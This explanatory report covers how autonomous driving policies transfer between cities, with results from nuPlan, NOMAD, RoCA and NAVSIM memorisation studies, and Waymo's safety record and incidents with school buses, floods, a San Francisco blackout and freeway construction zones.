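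Many companies rely on remote assistants to handle such cases. Koopman argues that driverless taxis are not yet viable for general use without them, and he identifies four requirements. The car must detect that it needs help, and the assistant must understand what has happened, including events before the call. The assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Finally, the company must keep assistants' mistakes rare, because the car can't check an assistant's answer about whether a light is red.

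Time is often the tightest limit. The delivery robot, at 6 km/h, takes about 7 seconds to cross a 12-metre road, but Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene. If the robot stops halfway to ask for help, it could still be there when traffic starts moving. It would be safer to ask before leaving the kerb and, once on the road, to continue to the nearest kerb unless something blocks the way, though this rule also has exceptions its designer won't have anticipated.

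Calls for help also come in bursts. Suppose eight assistants look after 500 robots, which together make 100 calls an hour, and each call takes three minutes. On average, only five assistants are busy. If a power cut then switches off the traffic lights and 200 robots call at once, the last one will wait more than an hour. Koopman lists power outages, hurricanes and earthquakes as events to plan for in advance, and driverless taxis have already had trouble of this kind.

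### Who answers for the cases left out?

ISO 21448 requires developers to consider misuse they could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention while an assistance system is steering. The user's behaviour therefore doesn't automatically excuse the developer. Deliberate abuse is outside the standard's scope, and the draft gives the example of using a fake hand to fool a sensor that checks whether the driver is holding the wheel. The standard covers remote operation where it can lead to a safety hazard, so a company has to consider its remote assistants too.

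The draft treats local customs more narrowly, considering road norms only where ignoring them could create a safety hazard. A delivery robot that pushes into a bus queue without endangering anybody would fall outside its scope, even though the people in the queue might well object.

The standard is also an engineering guide, and national law determines who pays compensation. The standard's requirements still apply after launch, though. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives one example of what companies might monitor in use: whether their estimate of the remaining risk at release was accurate.

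Koopman objects to companies that dismiss an embarrassing incident as a rare edge case. Safety depends on whether the training data covered the situation adequately, and a scene can be common on the street but missing from the data. The company chose that data, the operating conditions and the launch date. It may not be able to foresee the next new hazard, but it can estimate from its logs how soon one will come. It is therefore reasonable to hold the company responsible for having a working monitor, a safe fallback and enough staff in place. It is harder to justify letting the company alone decide how much risk is acceptable, because much of the risk falls on passers-by. A wheelchair user who depends on a clear dropped kerb might set a different limit.

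## Why does driving skill learned in one city carry over only partly to another?

A driving policy usually does worse in a new city, partly because the cities differ and partly because the policy has memorised some of the streets it trained on. Practice in a simulator built from the new city's map can recover much of the lost performance, but a map contains little about how local people drive.

Cities differ in at least four ways that matter to a driving policy. Most of the examples in the table come from nuPlan, a collection of 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.

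| What differs | Example | Where a developer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Road geometry | Lanes are often narrower in Singapore than in Boston | A lane-level map |
| Side of the road | Singapore drives on the left, the three American cities on the right | The map or the traffic code |
| Written rules | Whether a driver may turn at a red light | The traffic code |
| How drivers interact | In Pittsburgh, drivers often let the first oncoming car turn left when the light goes green | Mostly recordings, or experience on the road |

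These differences affect one another. A narrow street, for example, also changes who gives way to whom.

### Trained in Las Vegas, tested in Singapore

An early test of transfer between cities came with nuPlan. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network called UrbanDriver to imitate human drivers in Las Vegas, then tested it in all four cities. UrbanDriver plans a path from a map and the positions of surrounding road users, not from camera images.

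In the open-loop test, the researchers compared the planned path with the one the human driver took. In the closed-loop tests, the simulated car followed its own plan, so it could get into situations the human driver never faced. The other vehicles either replayed their recorded movements or used a simple car-following rule to react to the car. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| City | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
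|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Boston | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pittsburgh | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute the low scores in Singapore to driving on the left. That can't explain why scores were far lower in Pittsburgh than in Las Vegas, since both cities drive on the right. They also didn't train a separate model in each city for comparison, so some of the difference could come from streets that are harder for any model.

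In Las Vegas, the open-loop score, which measures how well a system predicts what a human driver would do next, was 0.91. The closed-loop score, which measures how well it drives, was only 0.57. Prediction is easier than driving, so a good open-loop score in a new city is weak evidence that a car could drive there.

### How much does the side of the road matter?

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested the effect of driving side separately from other differences between cities. They used nuPlan to train one policy on 3,200 nine-second scenarios from Boston and another on 3,200 from Singapore. A policy succeeds if the car reaches its goal before the scenario ends. The researchers then flipped each city's map, so that cars in the mirrored Singapore drive on the right. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which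 each policy succeeded.

| Policy trained in | Home city | Other city | Other city, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8 | 42.3 | 44.0 |
| Singapore | 55.5 | 36.7 | 38.2 |

In Singapore, the local policy did about 13 points better than the one from Boston, and mirroring the map recovered less than 2 of those points. In Boston, mirroring recovered about 1.5 points of a 19-point gap. The measured realism of the driving fell slightly on the mirrored maps, so mirroring may have introduced some oddities. Even so, most of the loss seems to have other causes.

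Driving on the wrong side caused some crashes. In one Singapore scenario, two cars running the Boston policy each drifted to the right and collided head-on. But only 3.9% of the policy's attempts in Singapore involved a collision. It left the road in 36.0% and ran out of time in another 20.5%. Leaving the road so often suggests that the policy had trouble with the shape of the streets, although the researchers don't give the same breakdown for Boston, where it also failed in 44% of attempts.

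### Practice on a map of the new city

A company can buy a map of Singapore more easily than it can record thousands of hours of driving there. Wang and colleagues developed a method, NOMAD, that adapts the Boston policy with little more than such a map:

1. The simulator loads a piece of the Singapore map, places vehicles at random on its lanes and gives each one a goal further along the road. The local speed limit and a rough estimate of traffic density determine how fast the vehicles start and how many there are.
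2. Every moving vehicle runs a copy of the same policy, and each copy acts on what it can sense from its own position. Researchers call this self-play.
3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning, using the experience of all the copies together. The researchers ran a billion steps of practice, which took 72 hours of computing on a data-centre graphics chip.

The reward at each step is

r = G − 0.75C − 0.75F

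where G is 1 if the vehicle reaches its goal, C is 1 if it collides and F is 1 if it leaves the road. Each is 0 otherwise. The formula contains nothing about comfort, courtesy or keeping to the correct lane, so a car could collect the full reward while driving in a way that no passenger would accept.

To prevent this, NOMAD penalises the new policy π for moving too far from the original Boston policy π₀. Training maximises

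J(π) = R(π) − λ · E[Σ π₀(a | o) log(π₀(a | o) / π(a | o))]

R(π) is the usual reinforcement-learning objective based on the reward, and o is what the vehicle senses. The sum over all possible actions a is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The weight λ was 0.08 in the main experiments.

Suppose the Boston policy has a 50% chance of braking gently in some situation. If the new policy does so 25% of the time, that action adds 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35, to the sum. If it does so 1% of the time, the action adds 0.5 × ln 50, or about 1.96. The penalty therefore discourages the new policy from dropping actions that human drivers in Boston commonly took. An action that the Boston policy almost never took adds almost nothing, so the new policy can still learn new movements that Singapore's streets require.

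After practice, the policy reached its goal in 87% to 94% of the Singapore scenarios, up from 42%. The range covers versions saved at different points in training, and those that reached the goal most often drove slightly less like people. A realism score, which measures how well the simulated driving matches that of recorded Singapore drivers, rose from 0.68 to between 0.76 and 0.77. Recorded human driving, replayed in the same simulator, scored 0.81.

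The replayed human drivers reached their goals only 88% of the time. The simulator rounds every movement to one of a fixed set of steps, and the rounding errors made some of the replayed cars miss, so this result doesn't mean that NOMAD drives better than people.

Further experiments indicated that the policy got most of what it needed to reach its goals from the Singapore map, while the Boston recordings kept its driving fairly human. A policy that practised only in Boston did much worse in Singapore than NOMAD, so practice alone wasn't enough. Another, given recordings of Singapore drivers and the same amount of practice, did only slightly better than NOMAD. A policy that learned from scratch on the Singapore map, without the Boston recordings or the penalty, succeeded about 99% of the time, but its realism score levelled off at 0.65 to 0.70.

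The local map is especially important because the test scenarios, though new, took place on streets where the policy had practised. All of nuPlan's Singapore scenarios come from one district, one-north. This is a fair test for a company that has mapped the streets where it plans to operate, but it doesn't show how well the policy would drive in the rest of Singapore.

NOMAD also took some information from local recordings. The maps had no speed limits, so the researchers estimated them from the highest starting speeds in the recordings, which they also used to estimate traffic density. A company could get both from other sources. Moderate errors in the density made little difference, but large ones clearly lowered the success rate.

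### What the simulated drivers can't teach

The simulated drivers haven't learned Singapore's customs, because they are copies of a policy that learned from people in Boston. If a company used the same method to adapt a policy to Pittsburgh, nothing would teach the copies the local custom of letting an oncoming car turn left first. They could all follow the usual rule, that the turning car waits, and drive together without trouble, yet be unprepared for a real Pittsburgh driver who turned in front of them.

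In the main tests, the other moving vehicles were also driven by copies of the policy. Wang and colleagues ran two more tests to check whether the policy depended on this. In one, the other vehicles replayed the movements of recorded human drivers. The policy succeeded less often than it did among its copies, but still far more often than the original Boston policy. The replayed cars behave like local drivers but can't respond to the policy's car, so this doesn't test whether the policy can negotiate with a local driver.

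In the other test, the researchers repeated the training five times and mixed vehicles from different runs. For one of the saved versions, the success rate was 90.9% among copies from the same run and 90.7% among vehicles from different runs, so the policy evidently hadn't developed habits that worked only with its own copies. But all five runs started from the same Boston policy and were penalized for departing from it, so the similar success rates are weak evidence about driving among people in Singapore.

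During practice, the policy learned to keep to Singapore's roads, but its speed and acceleration became less like those of Singapore's drivers. The part of the realism score for keeping to the road rose from about 0.55 to above 0.87, while the part for speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42. The part for distances and collisions stayed roughly the same.

Even this score covers only movement and doesn't directly measure horn use, signals or courtesy gestures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture is hard to learn from a map. The map also left out some physical features, such as kerbside parking, and the adapted policy was sometimes too cautious to get past a row of parked cars in time. The simulator gave the policy the positions of other vehicles directly, so the experiment didn't test whether cameras would have trouble in an unfamiliar city.

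### Do driving models remember the streets?

A policy can also do well in its home city because it recognises the place. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examined this in NAVSIM, a widely used test for models that plan a path directly from sensor data. It found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes, which are drawn from nuPlan, were within 4 metres of a training scene. Models were therefore usually tested on streets that appeared in the training data, though at a different time and in different traffic.

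They divided the four cities into separate areas for training and testing, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. The old and new tests used different scenes, so comparing their scores would have been misleading. Instead, they trained each model twice, once on the original training set and once on the new one, and tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on any of these scenes, but the original version had often trained on other scenes from the same street.

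The table gives scores out of 100, which combine safety, progress and comfort. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and laser sensors, while LTF and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP uses only the car's own motion, so it can't recognise a place. The last two columns divide the scenes by whether a car in the original training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction.

| Model | Original training set | Separate areas | Loss | Loss where a training car had passed | Loss elsewhere |
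|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The three models with sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points. Ego-MLP, which has no sensors, lost 1.5 points. That loss can't come from recognising streets, so part of the other models' losses probably also reflects differences between the two training sets. The last two columns are the strongest evidence for memory, because the original versions had no clear advantage on streets that no training car had passed. LTF did better after training on separate areas, but only because of about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore.

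For DiffusionDrive, training on the same street helped almost as much as training on the test scene itself. The original version's advantage was about 7 points on scenes that only it had trained on, compared with 6.9 on new scenes from familiar streets.

Most of the loss came from complete failures. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while its average on the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points. Some of these failures involved small physical errors. On a narrow road in Pittsburgh, two models trained on separate areas planned a path a few decimetres further left, crossed the edge of the road and scored zero.

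### Roads that no camera could see

DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw a map of their surroundings. About 65% of the area they draw is outside the cameras' view or hidden behind something. The original version of DiffusionDrive drew hidden roads almost as accurately as visible ones, with overlap scores of 0.65 and 0.66. This score is the area where the drawn and real roads coincide, divided by the total area covered by either. After training on separate areas, the scores fell to 0.48 for hidden roads and 0.54 for visible ones.

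Both models use only the current moment's sensor data, so they couldn't have relied on a view of the hidden road from a few seconds earlier. Most likely, they recognised the place and reproduced a layout from training. They also reproduced errors. In one scene, the official map left out some drivable ground, and so did the original versions of the models, while the versions trained elsewhere drew it.

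This memory also affected the planned paths. At a wide Boston junction without lane markings, the original versions of both models followed the route that the training cars had taken. When the models were trained on separate areas, LTF's path turned right and ran off the road, and DiffusionDrive's drifted left.

Learning to draw maps doesn't seem to be the cause. When Poh and colleagues removed that part of the training, the gap between the two versions of DiffusionDrive stayed at about 5.5 points, and the gap for LTF grew from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which doesn't draw maps at all, also lost points.

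A car can therefore rely on what it has learned about particular streets instead of on general driving skill. This may help a taxi that drives in only one district, as long as the roads there don't change. But a test on familiar streets overstates how well the car will drive in another city, and some of the skill it seems to lose there was actually local knowledge.

### An opposing result from Pittsburgh

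In another 2026 study, *Driving on Memory*, Christian Löwens and his co-authors instead concluded that memorised places were unlikely to explain how well models such as DrivoR drive. As Poh and colleagues describe the study, Löwens's team removed all the Pittsburgh scenes from the NAVSIM training data and found no drop in DrivoR's performance on a harder version of the test.

Poh and colleagues then removed Pittsburgh from the training data themselves and tested DiffusionDrive and LTF on NAVSIM's original recorded scenes. Both scored about 11 points lower in Pittsburgh and less than 1 point lower in the other cities. Ego-MLP scored 3.3 points lower in Pittsburgh.

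Several differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. The harder test includes artificial camera views, which show each street from positions the recorded car never occupied, so remembering the human driver's route may help less. The models also differed. Löwens and his co-authors got their result with DrivoR, whose performance fell the least of the three models with sensors when Poh and colleagues separated the training areas. Poh and colleagues did not repeat the Pittsburgh experiment with DrivoR or run any model on the artificial views.

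Removing all of Pittsburgh from the training data is also an imprecise test of memory, because it removes the city's road layouts and driving habits along with its specific streets. Comparing streets that training cars had and hadn't passed gives more convincing evidence, since the difference also appears within most of the cities. So far, there is good evidence that models remember streets in recorded scenes. Running the same models on recorded and artificial scenes would show whether this is also true for artificial views.

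### Learning from local recordings

The most direct way to adapt a policy is to train it further on recordings from the new city. In *RoCA* (2025), Yasarla, Han and colleagues compared this with a method they developed at the chip company Qualcomm. They trained a model called SparseDrive in Boston or Singapore and measured how far its planned path was from the human driver's over the next three seconds. The table gives the average distance in metres.

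| Training | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no adaptation | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Ordinary training, then local recordings | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| RoCA, no adaptation | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| RoCA, then local camera images only | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| RoCA, then local recordings | 0.49 | 0.51 |

RoCA builds a library of typical driving situations, each paired with a path that a human driver took. It measures how similar a new scene is to those in the library, combines their paths into a prediction, and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. During training, the main model learns to match these predictions, especially the more certain ones.

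This lets RoCA adapt without knowing what local drivers did. It takes camera images from the new city, predicts a path for each and uses that path as the training target. In principle, a car could do this while driving. But the predictions come from combinations of paths in the library, so they may be poor training targets for a manoeuvre that the library doesn't contain. A car that keeps changing its own policy is also hard to certify because, as Koopman argues about software updates, earlier test results may no longer apply.

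RoCA's uncertainty estimates can also help a company decide which recordings to use. Ordinary further training on a random 5% of the Singapore recordings reduced the error only from 0.90 to 0.89 metres. Training with RoCA on a random 5% reduced it to 0.71 metres, and using the 5% of scenes with the highest uncertainty estimates instead reduced it further, to 0.67 metres.

All of these tests were open-loop, so the car's errors never affected what it encountered next. They also used nuScenes, another collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. Poh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that about 85% of the standard nuScenes test set overlaps geographically with the training set. A model trained on Singapore recordings may therefore do better on Singapore test scenes partly because it has memorized the streets.

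### Reading the traffic code

Some local driving knowledge is written down. Boyi Li and colleagues' 2024 method, LLaDA, uses a large language model to read the local traffic code and correct plans that would break it. For example, most of the United States allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it. A language model could find that rule without any driving recordings from New York.

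Wang and colleagues consider this approach effective for explicit rules but weaker where good driving depends on the shape of the road, which traffic codes don't describe. They were presenting a rival method and didn't compare the two in tests, but their objection is reasonable. A traffic code can also conflict with how people drive. In Pittsburgh, the law requires drivers turning left to wait for oncoming traffic, so a car that relied only on the law would be unprepared for the local custom.

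### Wayve's claims about new cities

Wayve, a British driverless-car company, relies on a large model trained on varied driving data. In *The AI-500 Roadshow* (2025), the company reported a tour of 500 cities. According to Wang and colleagues, Wayve's results show that such a model can drive without local training in cities similar enough to those in its data, but still needs local demonstrations where traffic patterns differ distinctly.

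The company made these claims about its own system. Readers can't tell from the number of cities visited how often a person had to take over, how difficult the routes were or how many of the cities resembled places in the training data. A more useful figure would be the number of takeovers per thousand kilometres in each new city, before and after local training, on streets the model had never driven.

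## What has happened as driverless taxis opened in new cities?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading driverless-taxi company in the United States. It carried passengers in five cities in November 2025 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025) and ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas a year later (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Where Waymo has driven enough miles for a comparison, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But they have also passed stopped school buses, driven into floodwater and entered closed roadworks. All three failures happened again after the company had acted to prevent them.

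### How Waymo opens a city

In a new city, Waymo's staff first drive the cars by hand to record the streets, then sit behind the wheel while the software drives. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready*, the company compares the cars' driving there with a proven baseline to test the software and identify anything unusual about the city. Where necessary, engineers refine the software, check the changes in simulation and on the road, and include them in a regular update.

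Next, the cars run without a person behind the wheel. Employees usually ride first, which was Waymo's plan for San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver in July 2026. In Dallas and Houston, the company admitted people from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August. By then it had carried nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston. Freeways come later, and Waymo had not begun driverless tests on Dallas freeways when it opened the service there to everyone.

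Waymo claims that the local differences it has to handle are "becoming fewer with every city". This is plausible, since each city adds junctions and habits that the next one may share, much as training in more homes helped Physical Intelligence's robots in unfamiliar ones. But the company doesn't report how many changes it made in each city or how well the cars drove before those changes. Its 15 areas are also all in one country, with similar road signs and traffic on the right. London and Singapore, where it plans to operate, will be a harder test of the claim. Traffic in both cities drives on the left, although in the simulations by Wang and colleagues the side of the road mattered less than other differences between cities.

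### The safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows the injury crashes by area.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers, injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
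|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The five established areas account for all 271.3 million miles, so the total apparently includes no driving in Miami, Dallas, Houston or any other newer city. The 82% figure therefore doesn't directly measure how the cars perform in a place they have just entered.

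Atlanta, where Waymo had driven least, provides some indirect evidence of how the cars do in a new city. Their injury-crash rate there was within the range of the other four areas. That rate is based on only about seven crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles, but even 1.7 is far below the human rate. The percentages vary between areas mainly because the human rates differ.

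The human rates are estimates. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts the rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human figures leave out freeways.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, removed duplicates and trivial incidents, and judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the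 same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had just begun limited operation, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. This is the closest either set of figures comes to measuring a newly opened city, but the IIHS warns that the Austin sample was small. Waymo's later figures for Austin cover far more driving and look much better, but they include only injury crashes. David Harkey, the institute's president, thinks the current reporting system is too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

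The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies in the federal data don't publish their driverless mileage. Comparing operators abroad is similarly difficult. Wayve's tour of 500 cities was a much easier test than carrying the public every day with nobody at the wheel. In August 2026, The Star's page for *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) linked to news that Uber and the Chinese company Pony AI would deploy 2,000 robotaxis in Europe, but the size of a planned fleet doesn't show how well its cars will cope there.

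### More miles, more incidents

A growing fleet has more incidents even if its cars are improving. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

Rare problems also appear more often as a fleet drives more. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so a problem that arises once every ten million miles would have appeared about every five weeks. Over the year to June 2026, they averaged more than three million miles a week, and it would have appeared about every three weeks. A rise in incidents after an expansion therefore doesn't by itself show that the new cities are harder to drive in. Telling whether the cause was the new place, a rare event or more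 driving requires a closer look at what went wrong.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, gave this account in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) when it opened an investigation that October.

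Waymo explained the cause in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused this problem before. In August 2025, a routine update changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The combination of the features and the new prediction method sometimes made the software treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and move it on to clear the way, which was dangerous.

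Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

But the violations continued. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, cited 19 incidents that Austin's school district had documented. By late January the district had counted 23, including some after the correction, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of Atlanta's incidents came before the August update, the update can't have caused them.

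One of the later incidents had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children, then asked an assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the episode. Designers hope a car will wait and ask for help in a doubtful case, but wrong help is one of the risks of remote assistance that Koopman describes.

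In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That is a good sign, though schools were closed for part of that time.

Moving to a new city does not explain these failures well, since drivers have to stop for school buses all over the United States. Waymo's cars encounter them thousands of times a week, according to its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña. Growth alone would have increased the number of incidents but not their rate, and Waymo's engineers found the software fault while investigating a rise in the rate. The August update is the best explanation for the cluster that autumn, and a human error explains at least one later incident.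 Austin may have exposed the problem more than it caused it. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that film passing cars, and a city without them might have recorded far fewer violations.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The incident happened in San Antonio, and the flood swept the car into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026).

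In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo acknowledged that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. The cameras and other sensors had evidently detected the water, and the fault lay in how the car responded. The recall covered 3,791 cars. While it developed a permanent fix, the company narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads when and where they were likely to flood.

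The interim measure depended on knowing in advance that a road might flood, and it failed a month later. On 20 May, a weather station in Atlanta measured 4.27 inches of rain in two hours. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that one of its cars got stuck before the National Weather Service issued any flood warning and before the company's own triggers took effect (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

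Rachael Knudsen, a video journalist, was riding in another car that afternoon. Her car got stuck three times, turning a 20-minute commute into two and a half hours, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). It first pulled over for safety into a flooded car park, and a remote worker had to reverse it out. Then it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, although the water was shallower in the left-hand lane and other cars were getting through more easily there. A human driver could have followed those cars. The newspaper also asked Waymo what its cars would do if a burst water main flooded a road, which no weather control would predict, but the company didn't answer.

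The problem happened again in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused service at about 11 a.m., according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars had already held up traffic on flooded streets by then.

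The problem was not specific to San Antonio, one of Waymo's newer cities. The recall covers software dating back to March 2022, and the cars later had trouble in Atlanta and San Francisco, where they had already driven extensively. Any one car rarely encounters a deep flood, but expansion made such encounters more common across the fleet, partly because the cars drove more miles and partly because cloudbursts are more common in Texas and Georgia than in coastal California.

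### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but its cars occasionally send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

Waymo told Reuters that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day (*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). But so many requests for confirmation arrived at once that responses were delayed, and cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, at least 63 of which had to be retrieved by hand. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic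 lights went dark*, says the Bay Area fleet had just over 800 cars, so the larger number may count stalls rather than separate cars.

At 5:46 p.m., San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of her cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching an active fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reproduces the messages and reports that the company paused its service at 6 p.m. Other city officials had struggled to reach Waymo that evening.

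Waymo told a San Francisco city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its whole fleet of more than 2,500 cars, or roughly one person for every 36 cars (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). During the blackout, the staff faced the same kind of queue as the assistants in the delivery-robot example.

Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed the rules instead. He argued that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but regulators require one, and the mobile network failed along with the power. Both causes may have contributed. If Riggs is right, hiring more assistants would not have been enough, because some cars couldn't have reached them.

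Waymo said it would update its software so that its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that it also promised better emergency procedures and new training for fire and police crews. Fewer requests for confirmation should shorten the queues, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions. That is an improvement only if those decisions are usually correct. The cars have crossed 7,000 dark signals, which is fairly good evidence that they are.

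Waymo had carried passengers in San Francisco since 2022, so the city was not new to it. The company says its confirmation procedure dates from the early days of the service, when a smaller fleet would have sent far fewer requests in a blackout. The failure therefore came from a combination of a rare event and the fleet's growth. Similar trouble occurred on 4 July 2026, when Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock around the city's Independence Day celebrations.

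### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it sped up as it passed the construction signs. Potter counts more than a dozen such incidents in Waymo's recall report. According to NHTSA's recall notice, a car could enter a closed zone and keep driving at speed.

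Waymo stopped its freeway rides, worked on the problem and resumed them later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides for customers everywhere but continued testing with staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

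These cars were in regions where Waymo had driven for years, but freeways were new to the service. Roadworks are common, so it is hard to excuse the problem as a rare case. Waymo's overall safety figures can't show how dangerous this was, because the human rates used for comparison exclude freeways. Nobody was hurt in the November construction-zone incident, but such incidents put workers on foot at risk because they rely on drivers to respect the closure.

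### What a city has to agree to

Cities in California have little formal say over driverless taxis. The DMV decides where the cars may run, and the state's Public Utilities Commission must also approve passenger service. In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's permit to cover the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of southern California, but the company still needed the commission's approval to carry passengers in San Diego.

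Local officials mostly have to request changes rather than order them. After the gridlock on 4 July, Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards on emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school, and Austin was still repeating its request in January 2026. A regulator that controls the permit can achieve much more, as the freeway ban shows.

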